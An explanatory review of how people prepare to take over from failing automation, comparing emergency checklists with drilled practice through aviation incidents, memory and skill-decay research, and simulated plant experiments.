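# Checklists versus Drilled Practice for Human Takeover from Failing Automated Systems

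## The takeover problem and the two ways to prepare for it

Autopilots fly airliners for most of a flight, control systems hold chemical plants at their set points, and navigation computers keep ships on track. People supervise these systems and assume control when the automation fails, which is called a takeover. A takeover is easier when the automation detects the trouble and an alarm alerts the person, a case called a handover. It is harder when no alarm sounds and the person has to notice the trouble unprompted. Either way, someone who has mostly been watching must act within minutes, sometimes seconds, on a task they may not have done by hand for months.

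Operators of such systems prepare their staff in two ways. They write procedures for staff to read while handling a failure, and they drill the task, usually in a simulator, so that staff can do it with little or no reading. Drilling is expensive. The NASA paper *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) noted that most airlines treat training time as a fixed number of days a year and avoid adding to it, because it takes crews off regular flights. A checklist that could replace some of that practice would save a good deal of money. Whether it can depends partly on which part of the takeover it is meant to support.

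### A takeover in six steps

On 23 June 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 8, an Airbus A330 with 217 people on board, was cruising at 39,000 feet between Hong Kong and Tokyo while its crew steered clear of a storm. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) *Aviation Investigation Factual Report*, the aircraft entered high cloud with light turbulence, rain and hail. The captain's recorded airspeed dropped from about 245 knots to 110, and within a second the autopilot and automatic thrust disengaged. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A330-323 N805NW, Tuesday 23 June 2009* gives the NTSB's finding that ice crystals had most likely blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes whose pressure readings the aircraft converts into airspeed.

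The crew noticed the failure without effort because warnings and cautions came on as the autopilot dropped out, which made this a handover. They then had to stabilise the aircraft, which means keeping it in safe flight before they knew what was wrong. They held a set nose angle (pitch) and engine power, which together give a predictable speed even when the speed displays are useless, and the aircraft stayed within 150 feet of its altitude.

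They also had to diagnose the problem. The airspeed displays on both sides of the cockpit and the standby display were fluctuating, a stall warning sounded, the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer built-in protections, and messages reported disagreement between the air-data units. A real stall and a false speed reading need different responses. The crew treated the readings as false, which let them choose the unreliable-airspeed procedure and carry it out. In this short procedure, pilots turn off the autopilot and automatic thrust, then set pitch and power from a reference table.

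The speed readings returned to normal, and the crew re-engaged the autopilot and turned further from the weather. About 105 seconds after the first drop, the readings failed and the autopilot disconnected again, and the aircraft climbed about 250 feet before the crew brought it back down. They landed at Tokyo without injuries.

The six steps do not run in strict order. Stabilising continues throughout, and if a check fails, the crew returns to diagnosis. Crews can fail at one step after doing well at the others. A month before the Northwest flight, pitot probes iced up on another A330, TAM Airlines flight 8091 from Miami to São Paulo. The autopilot re-engaged twice, briefly, while the airspeed reading was still wrong. The nose rose to about seven degrees and the aircraft climbed from 37,000 to about 38,000 feet. The NTSB concluded that the attempt to re-engage the autopilot, followed by the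 pilot's own control inputs, had made the altitude excursion worse, though the aircraft was never close to a stall.

Noticing a failure is harder when the autopilot stays on. Burian and colleagues describe a Boeing 757 that crashed in 1996 after a blocked pitot tube fed a false airspeed to the captain's display and to the autopilot. The autopilot raised the nose to 18 degrees and thrust fell to a very low level, while the crew received overspeed and stall warnings at the same time. They agreed that the back-up airspeed display was correct but never flew the aircraft by it.

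### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why supervisors are badly placed to take over. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over is among the hardest jobs in the plant, and automation has removed the everyday control work that used to keep the operator in practice for it.

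Manual skill deteriorates without use, especially the sense of how much to act and when. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new level with few actions and the output settles smoothly, whereas a novice makes it swing around the target. An operator who has only monitored the plant for a long time may perform like a novice again. After taking over, this operator can make the output swing, and then cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing it. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often, and Bainbridge expected people to retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

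She also described a handicap that more training would not remove. A supervisor who has to act at once lacks the up-to-date picture of the plant's state and where it is heading that a person controlling it by hand has. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture.

A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload. The most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in training, which Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony.

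She thought it inadequate to expect operators to handle unfamiliar events *solely* by consulting written procedures, since these cannot cover every possibility and the operator has to fill the gaps. This leaves room for a checklist to work well when the failure is a known one and there is time to read. For faster failures she recommended manual responses so overlearned that they "buy time", which requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator. For failures that unfold within a few seconds she wanted an automatic response with no human takeover.

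Qantas flight 72 is an example of an unfamiliar event. On 7 October 2008 one of the A330's three air-data units began sending false values, the autopilot disconnected, and about two minutes later the flight-control computers pitched the aircraft down hard enough to injure at least 110 passengers. Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigators found that nobody had identified this failure mode in the unit's safety analysis, and Airbus issued a crew procedure for it only afterwards (*In-flight upset*, 2011). Airbus amended the procedure in December to cover a case in which the lights that confirm a switch-off fail to come on, and revised it again on 4 January 2009 after a similar event on another aircraft (ATSB, 2011). The pilots of flight 72 had no procedure for this failure, but they diverted and landed, and the investigators judged their responses timely and appropriate.

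Practice has a similar limitation, because instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody knows about. Bainbridge therefore wanted simulator training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She based her argument on earlier studies of operators and pilots. She did not compare practised and unpractised people at a takeover or specify how much practice is enough.

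### Checklists, memory items and on-screen aids

An emergency checklist is a list of steps, on paper or on a screen, that the crew read while they handle one named failure. The Flight Safety Foundation distinguishes a "do list", whose items the crew perform as one of them reads aloud, from a "verification list", which they use to confirm work already done. Most of an emergency checklist is a do list, unlike many routine checklists.

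Airlines collect these lists in a quick reference handbook, kept in the cockpit. Burian (2014), in *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, examined 11 sets of checklists from North American airlines, covering five aircraft types, and counted between 162 and 383 checklists in each. Finding the right one can therefore be difficult, especially for failures that the aircraft's sensors cannot detect, because the display shows no message with a title to look up. Checklists for these failures made up 13 to 36 per cent of a handbook.

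A memory item is a step so urgent that the crew must do it from memory before they open any checklist. The number of memory items varies widely between airlines, from 1 to 87 per handbook in Burian's sample. Many airlines also print them on a quick reference card so that a pilot can confirm them at a glance. Although memory items appear in the handbook, they rely on the pilot's recall in an emergency, so they depend on practice more than they replace it. Recall is not reliable. In the tabletop exercises reported in Au's *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, 16 Boeing 737 pilots made errors in identifying the failure, in selecting the checklist and in the steps themselves.

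On-screen aids show the next step of a procedure on the control display. Airbus and Boeing both fit them to aircraft. When sensors detect a failure, the matching checklist appears or joins a queue. For some items, the system detects that the pilot has pressed the right switch and marks the step complete. Burian and colleagues expected such systems to reduce the need for memory items and to help crews who lose their place after an interruption. The systems help less with failures that the sensors cannot detect.

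A written aid can also help with steps where one might not expect it to. When a Boeing 787 crew lost reliable airspeed in 2015, they set pitch and thrust from the handbook table and then, according to the ATSB, compared the table with their displays to work out which airspeed reading was the most accurate. The table helped them stabilise, diagnose and check. They still had to find it in the handbook, and the captain described the workload as high.

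### Drilled practice and refreshers

Drilled practice is repeated performance of the takeover task with feedback. Initial training brings a person up to standard, and a refresher is any later session meant to restore that skill. The retention interval is the time between when someone last used or practiced a skill and when they next need it. This interval is long for many emergency procedures. Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2003), in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, a talk to process-control companies, said that people practice such procedures twice a year or less and use them even more rarely.

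Practice helps most when there is no time to read a checklist. Burian and colleagues concluded from laboratory research that stress narrows attention and shrinks working memory, but that well-learned motor skills, such as handling the flight controls, hold up much better. They were less impressed by the simulator sessions of the time, in which instructors often gave crews one malfunction after another and reset the simulator before the crew had seen any of them through to landing. Crews rarely, if ever, met a failure for which no checklist existed, and when they followed a checklist, the light went out or the engine fire stopped. Such sessions train crews to carry out procedures, but give them little practice in diagnosing failures or checking whether a procedure has worked.

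Refresher training also covers only what its designers include. The manufacturer's recommended training programme had included unreliable airspeed since 2004, but Jetstar, an Australian airline, did not add it to recurrent training for A330 crews until October 2009. The ATSB (2011) found this after a Jetstar A330 lost reliable airspeed that same month. Qantas had begun this training in June that year, with discussion items and a simulator exercise, according to the ATSB's *Unreliable airspeed training*.

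The table compares the two kinds of preparation at each of the six steps. The entries are inferred from how the aids and the training work, and experiments could prove any of them wrong.

| Step | Checklists and on-screen aids | Drilled practice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Little: nobody opens a list before suspecting a failure | Familiarity with how a failure first looks |
| Stabilise | Reference values, once the first moments have passed | Strong: hand control and memory items |
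| Diagnose | Descriptions of the failure and values to compare with the displays | Good for faults met in training, weaker for new ones |
| Choose a procedure | Strong if sensors detect the failure, otherwise an index to search | Knowing that a list exists and where to find it |
| Carry it out | Strong: order and completeness | Speed, and attention left over for other work |
| Check the result | "If the alert remains" items and sensed confirmation | Knowing how the system should respond |

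### Four claims about replacing practice

People who say that a checklist can replace practice may mean different things. The strongest claim is that it can replace initial training, so that someone who has never learned the task could do it by following the list. A more modest claim is that it can replace refreshers, so that someone who learned the task properly but has not done it for months would do as well with a list as after another simulator session. Others may mean only that checklists reduce the amount of practice needed, so that sessions can be shorter or further apart. An opposing claim is that a checklist works only together with practice, because people need drilling to find the list, interpret it and use it while keeping the system under control. If that is right, an airline that cuts practice because it has good checklists also loses part of the value of the checklists.

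Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and much of the evidence from real operations cannot be used to distinguish between them. Burian and colleagues reviewed 107 incident reports that crews and others had filed with a confidential US reporting system. Crews handled 19 of 22 "textbook" emergencies well, compared with 6 of the other 85. Textbook emergencies were defined as those that crews had practised heavily and for which a good checklist existed, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of practice and checklists. These emergencies were also easier because they usually involved a single malfunction. The reports were voluntary, and people tend to file them when things have gone badly, so the proportions don't show how often crews cope in general.

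Single cases are no more decisive. In 1988 a Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and the crew estimated that they completed all or large parts of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes to landing, mostly from memory. One of them recalled consulting the emergency checklists only twice. The crew relied on what they had learned, so the case is no evidence that a checklist can replace learning. The NTSB judged that the existing handbook procedures were sufficient to prevent a dangerous situation on the Northwest flight, according to the analysis reprinted in accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*. It did not record whether the pilots read the pitch and power values from the table or already knew them. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that three weeks before the Northwest flight, the crew of Air France flight 447 met the same kind of failure and recognised that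 they had lost reliable airspeed, but did not carry out the procedure.

### What a fair test needs

An experiment can separate effects that are mixed together in incident reports, provided that the groups start with equal skill. Researchers would train everyone to the same standard and then randomly assign them to receive a checklist, a refresher, both or neither. The group with neither is needed to determine whether skill declined after training. Testing the claim about initial training would require another group that receives the checklist but no training.

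The retention interval, the time between training and test, has to be realistic. If the test comes a day after training, people remember most of what they learned, so the refresher has little to restore and a checklist will appear to work just as well. For airline procedures that crews practise twice a year, a realistic interval is around six months.

The failure should also come without warning. Participants who know that something is about to break are already looking for it, and may have the right checklist page open. Warning them therefore favours the checklist, which helps least in the first seconds of a failure. It can also make refresher training look more effective than it is, if the test repeats the failure that people have just rehearsed. Tabletop exercises are useful for studying recall and the choice of procedure, but participants don't have to keep an aircraft level at the same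 time.

Finally, researchers should measure the outcome as well as the errors. If they score performance by counting missed steps, and the checklist is the list of steps, the group that holds it has an advantage. Those people may still finish too late, or let the aircraft drift while they read. To measure the outcome, researchers can record whether the aircraft stayed near its altitude, whether the plant stayed within its limits, and whether the right action came in time to help. They can then easily compare the Northwest crew's altitude deviation of 250 feet with the TAM crew's 1,000 feet, regardless of how either crew used the handbook.

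## What theories of memory and time predict

### From stated steps to skill

Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, the ability to state a fact or a step, from procedural knowledge, the ability to perform the step. A pilot who has just read the unreliable-airspeed procedure can recite its steps, but also needs procedural knowledge to carry them out in cloud with a stall warning sounding. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the example of a novice chef who has memorised a difficult recipe but may still be unable to cook it precisely under time pressure.

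Practice turns stated steps into skill, which psychologists call proceduralisation. At first the learner has to recall each instruction, work out what it means on the equipment in front of them, and act on it, all of which takes attention. After many repetitions, the situation itself prompts the action, and the learner no longer has to recall the instruction. The National Research Council's *Optimizing Long-Term Retention and Transfer* (1991) describes such a skill as automatic. Researchers test for this by adding a second task, and they count the skill as automatic when neither task makes the other worse. Operators taking over from automation face much the same demand, since they have to control the system while working out what has gone wrong.

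Highly skilled people often cannot describe what they do or in what order. Pilots who struggle with a memory item in a tabletop exercise, as some did in Au's study, might therefore still perform it correctly in the cockpit.

A skill becomes automatic most easily when the learner makes the same response every time the same signal appears. Holding an aircraft level meets this condition fairly well. Diagnosis often does not, because a stall warning can mean a real stall on one flight and a blocked pitot tube on another. Practice should therefore make manual control automatic more easily than diagnosis.

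### Stored but out of reach

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed the New Theory of Disuse in 1992 to explain why people cannot always recall things they once knew well, such as a childhood address. As the Bjork Lab summarises it, the theory gives each memory two strengths. Storage strength is how well the person has learned something, and retrieval strength is how easily they can bring it to mind at a given moment. Disuse lowers retrieval strength but leaves storage strength intact, so an unused procedure is still in memory but hard to recall.

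The Bjorks attributed this loss to learning and practicing other things, rather than to time alone, in a passage quoted by Matuschak (2023) in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition*. Matuschak notes that they offered no data for the claim there. If it is right, a crew that spends every simulator session on engine failures is making its other emergency procedures harder to recall.

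Cues can bring back what a person has stored but cannot recall. The classic evidence is a 1966 experiment by Tulving and Pearlstone, which Bjork, Bjork and Caughey (2007), in *Retrieval as a Self-limiting Process*, credit with separating storage from retrieval. When participants tried to recall words from lists arranged by category, cues helped them produce words they could not recall unaided. Bjork (2001), in *Recency and Recovery in Human Memory*, reports that people recalled the latest word pairs in a series better than earlier ones, but showed no such advantage when they only had to recognise the words. The latest words were easier to retrieve, which no longer mattered once people could see them.

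A written step is a cue of this kind, so it should help an operator who once learned a procedure and has since forgotten parts of it. It may also protect against recalling an outdated version, because an up-to-date handbook contains only the current one. Bjork argues that people remember the newest material most easily at first, but older material most easily as time passes. After a long gap, a pilot could then recall the version of a procedure they learned first, even though the manufacturer has revised it.

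The theory gives less reason to expect a checklist to replace initial training. "Set pitch and power" reminds a pilot of something they have practised, but someone who has never flown has no such memory to recall. For that person, every line would have to be a complete instruction, which is possible for pressing a labelled switch but much harder for flying by hand.

A checklist should also do little to make operators faster. An operator who reads each step and then acts on it works slowly and attentively, like a beginner, even if they used to perform the whole sequence automatically. A checklist also cannot prompt anyone to notice a failure while the handbook is closed. These predictions rest mostly on experiments in which participants remembered word lists without having to control anything at the same time.

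### How fast skill fades

The size of the problem depends on how much skill people lose between uses. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 data points from 53 articles and found substantial loss. A larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It includes only skills with a physical component, so it excludes reciting a procedure. Each effect size is the difference, in standard deviations, between performance at the end of training and after a period without use.

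The average loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy, and by 0.06 for speed and for measures that combined the two. Tatel's dissertation, an earlier version of the same analysis, gives the predicted loss at different intervals:

| Months without use | Accuracy | Speed | Combined measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
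| 24 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 2.07 |

A loss of one standard deviation would take an average trainee to about the 16th percentile of the group's performance at the end of training. On average, people lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for combined measures. At that rate, a crew that practises an emergency procedure twice a year would lose almost half its gain in accuracy between sessions.

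These averages alone are not a sound basis for an airline's training schedule. In Tatel's analysis, the length of the interval explained only about 14 per cent of the variation between results for accuracy and 5 per cent for speed, and only about a quarter of the speed results came from intervals longer than a month. Individual skills can also decline much less than the average. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, trainees kept an estimated 76 per cent of their gain in speed and 68 per cent of their reduction in errors, although the true figure for errors could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 92 per cent.

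Tatel looked for task and study features that might explain the variation. Accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory ones, and more slowly when people had occasional opportunities to perform the task in between. It declined faster when experimenters had asked participants for speed, or for both speed and accuracy, than when they had asked for accuracy alone. Contrary to what one might expect, accuracy declined slightly more slowly on tasks with more components. These comparisons are between studies that may also have differed in other ways, and those differences may explain the results.

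The usefulness of a checklist depends most on which parts of a task people forget first. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, reviews a 1972 study of simulated space missions in which people's continuous control of the vehicle declined only moderately until three months had passed, while their performance of procedures had declined strongly after one month. In an older study of instrument flying, pilots also lost more skill on procedures than on tracking, and more on emergency procedures than on dynamic ones. The National Research Council adds that people mostly forget steps that neither the equipment nor the previous step prompts, and a checklist can supply those steps. It cannot supply hand control, which seems to last longer, but the operator needs that skill in the first seconds, when there is no time to regain it.

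However, people do not always forget long procedures. Gawron also describes a study in which people learned to run a conveyor-line painting process with 83 sequential steps and 24 numerical settings. They showed no significant loss after 70 days. One group had practised only with pencil and paper, reproducing the control actions and the system's responses, so practising a fixed procedure does not necessarily require a full simulator.

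Many studies may underestimate how much skill people lose, because participants relearn during the test. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn while being tested. In one tracking experiment that Gawron reviews, participants recovered the lost skill by the second or third trial. In the space-mission study, one warm-up improved performance and five restored it to the required standard. An average over several test trials would hide most of this kind of loss, and an operator facing a real failure gets only the first trial. The meta-analysis also warns that people can trade speed for accuracy. An out-of-practice operator who slows down may make no more errors than before, so a test that counts only errors would show no decline.

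### Eight weeks without use

Most experiments on skill decay use simple tasks and short intervals. In *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) trained 192 people on a complex task, a naval command simulation in which a player directs ships, aircraft and submarines in real time. The highest possible score was 100, and players who lost enough of their own forces could score below minus 100. The average score before training was about minus 90.

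Both groups received about ten hours of training, one over two weeks and the other within one week. After eight weeks without play, participants repeated the type of mission they had finished training on. The two-week group's average score had barely changed, from 20.06 to 19.01, while the one-week group's had dropped from 15.57 to 11.01. The researchers could not assign everyone at random because of people's timetables, but the groups had started at a similar level, and the difference held after adjusting for scores at the end of training. How an organisation spaces its training can therefore affect how much skill a checklist or refresher needs to restore.

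Participants then played a mission they had never seen, with unfamiliar equipment and two simultaneous attacks to defend against. Both groups scored about minus 14, so the two-week group's better retention gave it no advantage. Arthur and colleagues did not give anyone this mission before the eight-week break, so the low scores may reflect the mission's difficulty more than any forgetting. They do show that someone can keep a practised skill almost intact and still do badly when the situation changes.

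Some participants also watched short weekly videos of good and bad play during the break. The videos had no measurable effect on the familiar mission, but viewers did better than the others on the new one, averaging between minus 10 and minus 11, compared with minus 17. Watching someone explain mistakes may have taught them principles they could apply elsewhere. Motivation could explain part of the difference, because 22 of the 82 viewers had chosen to watch, from a group of 76 for whom the videos were optional. No group had a written aid for either mission, so the experiment cannot show whether a checklist would have helped more or less than the videos.

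Scores at the end of training correlated only weakly with scores eight weeks later, at 0.27 on the familiar mission and 0.14 on the new one. An organisation that certifies people on the last day of a course therefore does not learn much about how they will perform two months later.

### Is there time to read?

Even a perfect list is useless if the operator cannot finish the necessary steps in time. A simple condition captures this:

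**noticing + stabilising + finding the list + (number of steps × seconds per step) ≤ time window**

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose an operator takes 10 seconds to notice a failure and 15 to find the right list, which has 13 steps that take 5 seconds each. Excluding any time for stabilising, the total is 10 + 15 + (13 × 5) = 90 seconds. The operator would finish well within a 180-second window but would run out of time in a 60-second one.

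In the 60-second window, the operator would have time for seven steps, or only three if stabilising took 20 seconds. An operator who had drilled the procedure and could do all 13 steps from memory at 2 seconds each would need 36 seconds, including the time to notice. In the longer window, this extra speed would help little, and it would matter more whether the drilled operator missed a step.

The condition also shows where each aid could save time. An on-screen checklist that appears automatically reduces the time spent finding the list. Memory items let the operator carry out the most urgent steps without reading them, provided the operator remembers them. A shorter list saves time in proportion to the number of steps removed. Ordering the steps well saves more, because the action that prevents harm may then come second rather than thirteenth.

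Some of the terms can overlap. In a two-pilot cockpit, one pilot can fly while the other looks for the list, but someone alone in a control room must do both. The condition also assumes that the operator knows which list to look for. If the failure is ambiguous, the operator must first diagnose it, which can take longer than everything else combined.

Average times are not safe to use in such a calculation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take over from an automated car at its request. One earlier analysis in the review covered 520 cases, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. Within studies, a minority of drivers took much longer than the rest, so a window set by the average would give them too little time. Drivers also tended to respond more slowly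 when they had more time, so each extra second in the window adds less than a second of usable time. These times run only from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, and reading and carrying out a procedure would take additional time. A later section applies the condition to ships, using windows that researchers have measured under remote supervision.

### The cost of having watched

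When no alarm sounds, how quickly a person notices a failure depends partly on what the automation has left them to do. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. The students had to spot pairs of aircraft that would come too close and change the altitude of one. They first learned to do this by hand. Half then worked with higher-degree automation, which resolved conflicts by itself. The other half worked with lower-degree automation, which only highlighted aircraft converging at the same altitude and left the students to judge whether they would conflict.

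In both groups, the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts and missed six without warning. Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts the automation missed, a moderate difference (0.46 standard deviations). The groups did not reliably differ in the share of these conflicts they resolved. Students with the lower degree of automation made more unnecessary interventions.

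An extra 12 seconds would matter little in a three-minute window but would use up a fifth of a one-minute one. The delay arose within a single session, shortly after everyone had practised by hand, so months of disuse cannot explain it. The most likely explanation is the handicap Bainbridge described, which is that people who only watch a system lack an up-to-date picture of it. However, Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well participants understood the traffic. The delay could also reflect a difference in practice, because students with the lower degree of automation had to keep judging possible conflicts throughout. Either way, a checklist for resolving conflicts would not have removed the delay, since the students first had to notice the conflict.

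Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload was one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, and 1.40 times less likely when their fatigue was one point above average. The exact figures may not apply in working control rooms, because the participants were students rather than controllers and several findings from the team's previous study failed to replicate.

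### Where written aids should work, and where drills should fail

The structure of the task should make a large difference. In a fixed-sequence task, such as shutting down a pump, the steps always come in the same order. In a contingent-sequence task, the operator must read the situation to know which steps come next. In a parallel-sequence task, the operator must carry out two sequences at the same time. The simulated waste-water plant experiments in the next section use these three categories.

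Written aids should help most on slow, fixed-sequence tasks with a clear trigger. An alarm prompts the operator to open the list, each line supplies a step they may have forgotten, and there is time to read it. The advantage over having no aid should grow with the time since training. If a list still makes no difference on such a task six months after training, either the argument from memory is wrong or the participants had forgotten very little.

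On contingent-sequence tasks, a checklist can show the branches, but the operator has to judge which one applies. An operator who picks the wrong branch will carry out the wrong steps, even if they follow the list correctly. On parallel sequences, the reader has to keep two places at once and remember when to switch. Practice should help more here because it frees attention, although an on-screen aid that tracks both sequences might make up some of the difference. Written aids should do worst when time is short or the failure is ambiguous, especially when both are true.

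Drilled practice may also do badly in situations where checklists do. The consistent repetition that makes a response automatic also ties it to particular signals, so a failure that looks like the drilled one may set off the drilled response even when it is wrong. The National Research Council warns that trainees can perform well in training by relying on rote memory or on cues that exist only in the training setting. Gawron quotes a 1972 review which found that specific training is best for retaining one specific task, while general training is better when people receive more of it and the task contains some uncertainty.

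The opposing prediction is that routine drills build skill that doesn't carry over to other failures. To test it, researchers could have one group practice the same failure repeatedly and another practice varied failures for the same number of hours, then test both groups on the repeated failure and on one new to both. The first group should do better on the repeated failure and worse on the new one. If so, an operator worried about ambiguous failures would gain little by replacing checklists with more routine drills, and would need to vary the practice instead.

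## Experiments that set written aids against practice

Psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany tested several of these predictions on a simulated waste-water plant. They taught people, mostly engineering students, to start the plant, then asked them to start it again at least two weeks later. Some had a refresher during the gap, and others had an on-screen aid during the test. Because all of them had first learned the start-up by hand, the experiments can show whether an aid can replace a refresher, but not whether it can replace initial training. A French driving experiment that compared a manual with simulator practice addresses initial training more directly.

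### The simulated plant

In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) used three versions of the start-up of a simulated plant, one for each type of task. The operator sets valves and switches on heaters on a computer display to separate waste water into fresh water and gas.

In the fixed-sequence version, students had 180 seconds to complete 13 steps. Nine were actions, such as setting a valve to 500 litres an hour, and four were waits, such as waiting until a tank held 200 litres. The contingent version began with the same 13 steps. Students then had to read the temperatures of two heaters and carry out one of two four-step endings, each with its own settings. In the parallel version, they worked through the 13 steps while watching the level of another tank, and had to adjust a valve and a heater if it rose above 75 per cent or fell below 25. They had 240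 seconds for each of these last two versions.

Frank and Kluge measured how many litres of purified gas each student produced. They also recorded mistakes, such as a wrong valve setting, as a share of all possible mistakes. The plant yields gas only after the last steps, so a student who makes few mistakes but works slowly can still produce very little. Students also had to report a tank's level every 50 seconds, to measure their spare attention.

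Training took 120 minutes. Students explored the plant twice, started it with a manual, and then started it four times without help. Frank and Kluge kept only those who produced at least 200 litres of gas, or 100 on the contingent task, in at least one of these four attempts. Students' best attempts at the fixed sequence took about 90 to 100 seconds on average, which left nearly half the time window unused. Two weeks after training, students took the test without a manual, and only their first attempt counted.

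The researchers assigned students to groups at random and measured output separately from mistakes, as a fair test requires. However, starting a plant is only part of a takeover. Nothing had failed, and the students knew which procedure they needed and began when they were ready. The experiments tested how well people carry out a procedure and, in the contingent version, make a simple diagnosis, but not how well they notice a failure or stabilise a system.

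### Practice against other refreshers

One week after training, three of the four groups in each study had a refresher of about 30 minutes. The practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual. Each student in the skill-test group started it once, alone with the experimenter, after reading that a small town depended on them for water and that they had only one chance. The third group did symbolic rehearsal, working on the procedure without operating the plant. They put the steps in order, filled gaps in a text, looked for errors in a faulty sequence and marked their own answers. The fourth group had no refresher.

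Of the three, symbolic rehearsal is the most like studying a checklist between uses. The practice group also had a written manual, but only during the refresher, so its results show the combined effect of practice and the manual.

Frank and Kluge recruited 240 students, 80 for each task, and analysed the results of 226. The table gives each group's average at the test.

| Task and measure | Practice | Skill test | Symbolic rehearsal | No refresher |
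|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: mistakes | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Fixed: litres of gas | 207 | 135 | 113 | 83 |
| Contingent: mistakes | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Contingent: litres of gas | 106 | 160 | 0.6 | 19 |
| Parallel: mistakes | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Parallel: litres of gas | 294 | 159 | 157 | 44 |

On every task, the practice group made about half as many mistakes as the group with no refresher. Frank and Kluge did not test this difference separately. Calculated from their published averages and standard deviations, it is large, at about 1.2 standard deviations on the fixed and contingent tasks and 1.3 on the parallel task.

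On the fixed and parallel tasks, students in the three refresher groups, taken together, made significantly fewer mistakes and produced significantly more gas than students who had no refresher. On the contingent task, neither difference was significant (p = 0.085 for mistakes and 0.074 for gas). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the refreshers had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

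On the contingent task, the practice group made significantly fewer mistakes than the skill-test group (p = 0.007). The combined test does not show that refreshers fail on such tasks, because it averages practice with two refreshers after which students still made 60 per cent of the possible mistakes, compared with 67 per cent for students with no refresher.

Output on the contingent task also varied widely, from 0 to 388 litres in the practice group and from 0 to 496 in the skill-test group. Some students did about as well as they had in training while others produced nothing, so the skill-test group's higher average is not good evidence that a skill test works better than practice (p = 0.247). The symbolic rehearsal group had done half an hour of exercises on the procedure, but almost none of its 18 students could complete the start-up in time. Their highest output was 11.33 litres and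 their average was 0.63, so one student produced a little gas and the other 17 produced none. The skill-test group produced significantly more than the symbolic rehearsal group (p = 0.001).

Symbolic rehearsal looked better on the fixed sequence, where its results did not differ significantly from the skill test's. This fits the idea that written material is most useful when the order of steps never changes. But the skill test did not differ significantly from practice either, even though the practice group produced about 50 per cent more gas. With around 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

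On the parallel task, the practice group produced significantly more gas than the skill-test group and reported the tank level more often. The groups did not differ significantly in mistakes (p = 0.082). Frank and Kluge explain the practice group's advantage by arguing that only further practice lets people rehearse dividing their attention between two sequences.

They concluded that no single refresher is best, but suggested that a skill test might be the most worthwhile because it takes less time. The support for that suggestion is weak, because by their own description each refresher took about 30 minutes, and the practice group made significantly fewer mistakes than the skill-test group across all three tasks (p = 0.001). However, the practice group started the plant four times and the skill-test group only once, so the amount of practice may explain the difference better than the type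 of refresher does.

Even the students who practised lost much of what they had learned. On the fixed sequence, their average output fell from 329 litres in training to 207 at the test, while the average for students with no refresher fell from 337 to 83. These figures somewhat exaggerate forgetting because they compare each student's best attempt in training with the first attempt at the test. But this difference in scoring is unlikely to explain most of the drop on the parallel task, where output without a refresher fell from 490 litres to 44.

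The practice group had last started the plant one week before the test and the other groups two weeks before, so the comparison favours practice. On the parallel task, Frank and Kluge excluded students who had produced too little gas in training. This removed six of the 20 students with no refresher but only one from the other three groups combined. The students left in the no-refresher group were its better learners, so the true benefit of the refreshers may be larger than the table shows.

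### The first attempt under stress

A second experiment compared practice with no refresher. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, trained 80 engineering students on the fixed sequence and analysed the results of 76. One week after training, about half practised the start-up four times, again with access to the manual. Everyone took the test two weeks after training.

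Just before the test, about half the students in each group went through a standard stress procedure. They gave a speech as if in a job interview and counted backwards in steps of 17, on camera, in front of two people in white coats who deliberately gave no feedback. The others did a similar speech and arithmetic task without an audience or a camera. Saliva samples showed that the stress hormone cortisol rose in the stressed students and stayed stable in the others.

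| Group | Litres of gas, first attempt | Tank reports, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refresher, stress | 276 | 2.42 |
| Refresher, no stress | 257 | 3.00 |
| No refresher, stress | 150 | 1.55 |
| No refresher, no stress | 127 | 2.05 |

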